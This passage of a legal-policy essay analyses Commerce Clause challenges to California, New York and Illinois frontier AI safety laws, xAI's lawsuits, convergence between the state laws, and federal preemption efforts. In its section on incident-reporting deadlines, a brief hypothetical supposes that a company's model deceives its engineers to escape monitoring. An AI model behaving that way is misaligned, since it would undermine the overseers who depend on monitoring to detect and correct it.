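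Justice Barrett might see an AI safety law differently. The frontier statutes define a catastrophe partly as more than $1 billion in property damage, which a court can weigh against compliance costs more easily than it can weigh a moral objection. A challenger would then get the balancing test that the pork producers were denied, but would have to show that the costs clearly exceed the value of making such a disaster less likely.

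In Part IV-C, Gorsuch reasoned that producers could give all their pigs more room, keep complying pork separate, or leave the California market to competitors. He wrote that the Commerce Clause protects the interstate market, but not a particular company's "methods of operation". Only four Justices joined this part, so it is a plurality opinion. However, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented from the result, treated it as controlling on the Pike claim. Lower courts have good reason to follow it, but a developer with strong evidence of cost might do better at the Supreme Court.

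### Signs of a vulnerable AI law

Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the pork decision to AI. The law firm wrote this memo at the request of the American Innovators Network, the group that campaigned against the RAISE Act. According to the memo, a Pike challenge has the best chance against laws with one of these features:

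- Companies cannot avoid the law by leaving the state's market.
- Companies cannot separate complying from noncomplying production, for instance because they need a single, uniform method.
- Companies cannot pass the cost on to their customers.
- The burden falls disproportionately on consumers in other states.

The list draws on Part IV-C, which the memo mistakenly presents as the opinion of the Court. The memo also overlooks Part IV-D, in which Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Barrett refused to count noneconomic harms in other states as burdens on commerce. That could matter for AI, since a challenger might want a court to count damage to national security. Despite its client's interests, the memo acknowledges that Pike claims rarely succeeded even before 2023 and that the pork decision made them harder to win.

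The Eighth Circuit's decision in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), which the memo also discusses, shows that the limit on extraterritoriality still has some force. Minnesota had tried to control the prices drug manufacturers charged wholesalers. The court struck the law down because those sales took place outside Minnesota, and it held that a challenger need not show discrimination when a state controls the price of a wholly out-of-state transaction. The frontier statutes do not set prices, and the decision does not bind federal courts in New York, California or Illinois. A developer would have to persuade a court to extend the Eighth Circuit's reasoning from prices to safety duties.

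The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled similarly in *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015). It struck down part of a California law that made residents pay artists a royalty on works they resold in other states. California could not regulate a sale in New York even though the seller lived in California. The case predates the pork decision, so its present force is uncertain.

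### Three duties for the Texas company

The RAISE Act requires the Texas company from the earlier example to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. Suppose New York also barred developers from offering a model in the state unless they had removed research on dangerous viruses from its training data. None of these duties discriminates, because each would apply equally to a company in Manhattan.

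The framework duty would probably survive both other tests. It applies only if the company chooses to offer its model in New York, as Proposition 12 applies only to businesses that choose to sell pork in California, and it leaves the product's design to the company. If the company objected that a document about its work in Texas is not part of what it sells, New York could answer, as it could on jurisdiction, that the model is on sale in New York.

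The burden also looks small. Bores cited a rough estimate that compliance would take one employee. Even if it took ten, at $500,000 a year each, it would cost a company at the act's revenue threshold 1 percent of its revenue.

A duty to report incidents burdens companies even less, but it is harder to say which incidents a state can ask about. If someone steals the weights of the model that New Yorkers use, New York has an obvious interest in prompt notice, even if the theft happened at the company's servers in Virginia. A state's interest is less obvious when the incident involves a model that the company uses only in its Texas offices. New York's act seems not to cover such an incident, but SB 53 has no territorial clause, so California might demand a report.

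That demand would come close to the direct regulation of out-of-state conduct in *Edgar*. California could answer that the company has ties to the state if it sells other products there, and that an escaped model could harm Californians. Arnold & Porter suggests that significant effects inside a state may justify such a rule, but that merely doing some business there may not. A court could avoid the constitutional question by reading SB 53 to exclude the incident.

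The training rule would reach furthest into the company's work, but it too would probably pass the extraterritoriality test. Like Proposition 12, it sets a condition on in-state sales that depends on how the seller made the product. The result would change if New York applied the rule to every model the company trains, including those it never offers in the state. The company could not escape such a rule by leaving New York, just as OpenAI could not escape the order against new models that Florida has requested. The version limited to New York sales would face its main difficulty under Pike balancing.

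### One model, one training run

The strength of a Pike claim depends in large part on whether the company can comply for New York alone. With geofencing, which means blocking users or treating them differently according to their location, the company can withdraw from the state, show New Yorkers different warnings, apply stricter filters to their conversations, or direct them to a separately fine-tuned copy of the model. Arnold & Porter considers a Pike claim relatively unlikely to succeed where companies can divide their market this way.

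Geofencing can't confine the effects of a rule about the original training data to New York. The company would have to train a second large model for New York, train its only model to New York's standard, or leave the state's market. If it chose the single model, a virologist in Ohio would get a less useful product because of New York's law. This fits two items on the memo's list: production that can't be separated by state, and harm to consumers elsewhere.

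These facts might still not be enough. The four Justices behind Part IV-C could say that the company has the same three choices as a pig farmer. Kavanaugh thought those choices were unrealistic for pork because California has 13 percent of the consumer market, which many producers cannot afford to lose. Gorsuch replied that this reasoning would give small states more power than large states over sales within their borders.

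Chief Justice John Roberts gave more weight to the claim that Proposition 12 forced even farmers who did not want to sell in California to comply. An AI company has a weaker case on that point than the farmers did, because it can block New York subscribers without affecting its service to anyone else.

Developers that release open weights have a better argument. They cannot avoid section 1425 of the RAISE Act by withdrawing a downloaded model from New York, and they have no paying customers to pass the cost on to. They closely resemble the producers Roberts was concerned about, who do not want to sell in the regulated market.

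A state could respond that giving a model away is a method of operation, and that the Commerce Clause does not protect methods of operation. The memo accepts that this response might succeed, and adds that the developer might have to show it could not switch to advertising or paid access. The developer's argument may matter little for the framework duty, because one published document satisfies that duty wherever copies of the model go. It would be much stronger against a training rule, because New York would then determine what every user in the world could download.

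### The internet and the equality of states

In an older line of cases, courts treated the internet as something only Congress could regulate. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal court in Manhattan blocked a New York law against sending minors harmful sexual material online. Judge Loretta Preska reasoned that website operators could not keep New Yorkers out, so the law would govern their conduct everywhere. She also compared the internet to railways and highways, which need consistent rules. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado, adopted similar reasoning in *ACLU v. Johnson* (1999).

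The factual premise has weakened since then. Websites now routinely estimate where a visitor is, and some pornography sites have blocked entire states rather than check their visitors' ages. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes criticized *Pataki* on similar grounds in 2001, and the U.S. Supreme Court quoted their article when it rejected the pork producers' broad rule. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog makes the related argument that the presidential order against state AI laws relies on "increasingly outdated assumptions about technological uniformity". The old premise still holds for open weights, because the developer does not control who runs a copy or where.

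The argument for uniform rules does not depend entirely on geolocation. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Court struck down an Illinois rule on truck mudguards partly because a driver arriving from a state with a different standard might need two to four hours of labor to change them. Gorsuch wrote that "Pigs are not trucks or trains" in response to the pork producers' use of such cases.

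AI services are more like interstate trucking than pork is, because they constantly cross state lines and other businesses depend on them. But disclosure laws do not stop these services from crossing state lines. The comparison with trucking would be stronger if one state required training data that another prohibited, because no single model could then comply with both laws.

Some challengers rely instead on the "horizontal separation of powers", the idea that states are equals and so may not govern each other's territory. The Court mentioned this principle in the pork decision but did not define it. Kavanaugh suggested that rules like Proposition 12 might also violate the constitutional clauses on import duties, the rights of other states' citizens and respect for other states' laws. The Due Process Clause provides firmer precedent. In *Home Insurance v. Dick* (1930), the Court held that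 Texas could not apply its law to an insurance contract made and to be performed in Mexico. These theories would help a developer most against a law covering models it never offers in the state, and they add little to its case if it sells the model to New Yorkers.

### What litigants have argued

At least one developer has made these arguments in court. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) includes one count on extraterritoriality and the horizontal separation of powers, and another on Pike balancing. The company is based in California and has customers but no office in Colorado.

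xAI's main objection is that Colorado's act protects every Colorado resident, even one who is traveling. xAI says it could be liable under Colorado law if a clinic in another state used its model Grok in a medical decision about a visiting Coloradan. New York's RAISE Act depends instead on the model's presence in the state, so a court could accept this objection without casting doubt on that act.

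On Pike balancing, xAI argues that it would have to alter its products nationwide. It says that retraining Grok would take significant investment, but the Pike count includes no dollar figure. xAI also compares AI to "the internet, rail, or highway". Courts in Colorado may be more receptive to that comparison than courts elsewhere, because *ACLU v. Johnson* is precedent there.

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24 on different grounds, arguing that the act violates the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting efforts to increase diversity. Three days later, a magistrate judge approved the parties' request to pause the case. Under the order, Colorado may not enforce the act, or a replacement passed in the same session, until two weeks after the court rules on a motion that xAI had not yet filed.

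Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described the case as the first win for the department's AI task force. The pause was a practical success, but Colorado had agreed to it, and the docket reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* showed no ruling on the constitutional claims by mid-November.

In the meantime, Colorado replaced the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the new act on May 14. It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers and takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it. The court anticipated such a change in its April order, which lets xAI amend its complaint, so the Commerce Clause claims may return in a different form.

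The Colorado complaint also alleges that the disclosure duties compel speech, which violates the First Amendment unless the state can justify it. A frontier developer could make the same argument against a duty to publish a safety framework, even if the Commerce Clause allows that duty.

xAI challenged a Minnesota law in July 2026 that bans AI tools that produce realistic nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment theories in the suit. The trial judge refused to block the law on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after it passed to sue. The Eighth Circuit put the law on hold on October 2 while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The same court had struck down Minnesota's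 drug price law under the Commerce Clause a year earlier, but it did not have to decide whether that ruling applies to AI because xAI made no Commerce Clause claim.

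## Whether one or two states now set national rules

Critics of the state laws say a few legislatures already govern AI development for everyone. Frazier and Thierer's *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* accuses lawmakers in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of trying to "impose their will on the rest of the country". OpenAI has described much the same development with approval.

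A state is a de facto national regulator if its law causes developers to change what they do everywhere, not just for the state's own residents. A safety document that a company publishes worldwide doesn't count if the company would have published it without the law. Copying by other states shows that California influences legislatures, but not that its law has changed what any developer does.

### What developers changed

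The geographic half of the definition is easy to satisfy, because a document on a public website is the same in every state. On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan explains how the company evaluates risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control and how it would respond to an incident. None of this is specific to Californians. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with Europe's privacy law. This forecast is plausible for duties that a company can meet with a single document.

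It is harder to show that the law caused the change. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. Bullock (2025) likewise writes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that every frontier developer already writes and publishes the protocols SB 53 requires. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine sets of rules and commitments, including six state bills. The heaviest state proposals failed, and those that became law "mirror industrial practice", according to CSIS. Sixteen AI companies signed the Seoul safety commitments in May 2024, more than a year before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and four more joined later.

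European law is another possible cause. CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any state law. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer told Newsom that the EU's code of practice "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California" (Lehane 2025). A developer that has prepared to comply with the EU's rules has therefore already done much of what California requires.

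California did add a requirement to publish. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a post in nomadsvagabonds' personal newsletter, points out that the European code mostly provides information to regulators and customers and treats public disclosure as optional, while SB 53 makes it mandatory. SB 53 also makes it harder for developers to backtrack. Anthropic argued that without the law, competition could tempt them to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs. If that is right, the law matters most when a developer wants to publish less than before, and it may look redundant until then.

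The duties most likely to have changed companies' conduct are probably the requirements to send the state reports on incidents and on the risks of internal use. A company can file these reports without changing its models. None of the three statutes dictates training data, model behavior or a maximum level of risk, so California at most sets a national rule on disclosure.

Illinois may provide a clearer test because, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, no other US jurisdiction requires an independent audit of a developer's safety practices. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework has to examine the whole company, so an audit for Illinois would in effect be a national audit. If developers hire auditors in 2028 whom they would not otherwise have hired, Illinois will meet both parts of the definition.

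### How far the state laws have converged

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and its version was different and in several ways stricter. Governor Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* sets out the changes:

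- The original act covered developers by what they spent on computing, more than $5 million on one model and $100 million in total. The new text uses California's revenue threshold instead.
- "Critical harm", which began at 100 deaths or serious injuries, became California's "catastrophic risk", which begins at more than 50.
- The yearly independent audit disappeared, as did the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
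- Maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

The law firm describes the new definition of a frontier model as "lifted nearly verbatim" from California's. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* calls the episode a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect". California's law therefore spread new rules and also replaced stricter ones in New York. Illinois then adopted the same template but restored the audit that New York had dropped. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, and its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the president's threats against state AI laws, describing her state as "pretty independent" (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)).

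Some of the shared text did not originate in California. CSIS traces the high computing thresholds in state bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In July 2025, before any of these bills was law, the Carnegie Endowment found that the California and New York bills and one in Michigan would all make developers publish safety protocols. The states drew partly on the same sources, including the companies' own practices.

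The most visible remaining difference is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Suppose that on a Friday evening, engineers at the Texas company from the earlier example find signs that the model it sells in New York has deceived them to escape monitoring, in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. The company's report to New York is due by Monday evening. Its report to California is due 15 days after that Friday, on a Saturday. The California deadline may be even later, because California counts from when the company discovers the incident, while New York counts from when the company has reason to believe one occurred.

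To meet the shorter deadline, the company needs engineers who can classify the event over a weekend and lawyers who can approve a report before anyone fully understands what happened. Some of its reports will turn out to be mistaken or trivial. Cooley doesn't estimate the added cost, but it is probably modest. California and New York both already require notice within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so a company has to be able to respond at night and on weekends anyway. But it can't investigate the same incident on two schedules, so from January 2027 New York's deadline will in practice govern the first days of an investigation everywhere.

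New York's other additions may matter more in the long run. Its new office in the Department of Financial Services can write regulations and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", while SB 53 gives no comparable power to the agency that administers it. New York could therefore adopt rules that differ from California's without new legislation. New York's law is weaker on employees' rights, because the March amendments removed the RAISE Act's whistleblower protections and California kept its own.

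### What the developers asked for

The leading developers say they prefer a federal law, but have responded quite differently to the state laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, calling a federal approach better than "a patchwork of state regulations" but adding that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It had been less supportive of the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that the earlier bill's precise tests would have been too rigid and soon out of date. Anthropic also wanted SB 53 strengthened over time, with more detail about tests and a regulator able to update the rules.

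OpenAI moved further from its 2024 position, when it opposed SB 1047 in a letter asking for federal policies "rather than state ones". In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, it accepted that California would act but asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane argued that national bodies, unlike states, can run tests that require sensitive information and national security expertise. The proposal's weakness is that such agreements are voluntary and may cover only a few specific tests, as *The Safe Harbor Trap* points out.

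OpenAI got a small part of what it wanted from California and New York. Both states let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. Signing the European code does not count as compliance, and developers must still publish a framework.

By July 2026 OpenAI was praising the state laws. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls the process "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another and so "create a de facto national standard". Lehane lists published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the core elements. He also warns states against "mission creep" and says they should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. OpenAI's support thus depends on other states staying close to California's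 law, because a state that adds its own requirements brings back the problem the company wrote to Newsom about. OpenAI accepts more variety on other subjects. In August 2026, for example, it supported a California bill on children's use of companion chatbots (OpenAI, 2026).

For Google, Microsoft and Meta, we have to rely more on what they signed or refused to sign. Google and Microsoft both accepted the European code in 2025, and by mid-2026 both had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to CSIS. That fits a preference for national or international rules but is not a position on SB 53. Meta refused to sign the European code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. Meta also belongs to the AI Alliance, which had warned New York against the RAISE Act. A state law with penalties may make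 more difference to a company that resists voluntary codes than to Anthropic.

### The federal response, from the moratorium to the executive order

Congress first tried to stop states from regulating AI in 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into that year's main budget bill. It would have kept states from enforcing most laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and systems, though not laws that made AI easier to deploy. Its backers shortened it to five years before the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

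The idea returned within months. On November 17, news reports said that House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill, and President Trump backed the idea on social media the next day (Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". Several prominent Republicans disagreed. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* reports that Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed the effort, citing the states' role in protecting consumers when there are no federal rules. House and Senate negotiators left preemption out of their compromise defense bill.

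Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order could not preempt any state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to the Constitution, treaties and federal laws passed by Congress. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. The president can use one to direct the attorney general to sue a state, but a judge will decide the case under existing law. Federal agencies can sometimes displace state law through regulations, but only with power that Congress has given them. Bullock notes that the order does not purport to preempt state laws, although some headlines suggested it did.

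The order directs officials to pressure the states in other ways. It instructed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. It also instructed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state law, and agencies to look for grants they could withhold. A leaked draft had criticized SB 53 by name and called catastrophic risk a "purely speculative suspicion", but the signed order mentions neither the law nor the risk.

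Bullock thinks the threat to funding has the most potential to affect state legislation. The order targets the part of a $42.45 billion broadband program that states had planned to spend on things other than building networks. That part may exceed $21 billion. Small states with large rural populations need the money more than California or New York does, so the threat is weakest against the states whose frontier laws matter most. The threat also has legal problems, since the Constitution gives Congress control of spending. Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* also reports doubts about the agencies' powers. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that expansive theories of the Federal Trade Commission's statute "typically fail".

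The commission went ahead anyway, voting 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026, to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's 2024 AI act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

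The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. Its main court action so far has been to join xAI's suit against Colorado. The Associated Press reported in June that the White House had given no sign of taking a state to court over an AI law, which is correct only if cases that a company started are excluded. Broadband Breakfast's account of the year, published on November 29, mentions no federal suit over the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes a second Justice Department task force with a different job, which is to coordinate enforcement in cases involving AI.

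The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with helping to narrow legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but says it did not stop the three frontier laws. The claim about Colorado is hard to verify because the state had postponed its act before the order and also faced xAI's suit.

### The bills in Congress

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from adopting, keeping or enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. States could still apply general laws and regulate how companies offer and use AI. This clause is much narrower than the moratorium, which had threatened hundreds of state laws, but it directly targets the kind of regulation in the frontier statutes. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that it could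 preempt all three.

In exchange, the draft would have written much of their content into federal law. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and California's 15-day deadline, and required audits by federally licensed organizations every six months. This is good evidence of the states' influence, but it also shows how Congress could end that influence. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labor. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that preemption can't succeed without a bipartisan deal, even with all three branches of government involved.

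Obernolte, Trahan and other members followed with the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It would go well beyond the state laws by letting the secretary of commerce suspend the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and help enforce the act, but states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this clause is aimed at statutes like SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act. Because all three already exist, the word "new" leaves room to dispute whether they would survive.

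On September 24, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately, citing recent incidents. Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison, one of the 26, wants a law that does not preempt state regulation and lets state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, according to his office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).

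The November midterms strengthened that side. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to continue but sees a chance of a federal standard. On November 19 Trahan published a new outline that calls for "floor preemption", in which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, and the answer may differ by provision. For example, New York's law is stricter than California's on reporting deadlines but weaker on whistleblowers.

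Whether a single state can keep setting national practice depends largely on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling for state rules. If Congress adopted the June draft's 15-day deadline as a ceiling, New York's 72-hour rule would no longer apply. If it adopted the deadline as a floor, developers would still have to meet New York's.
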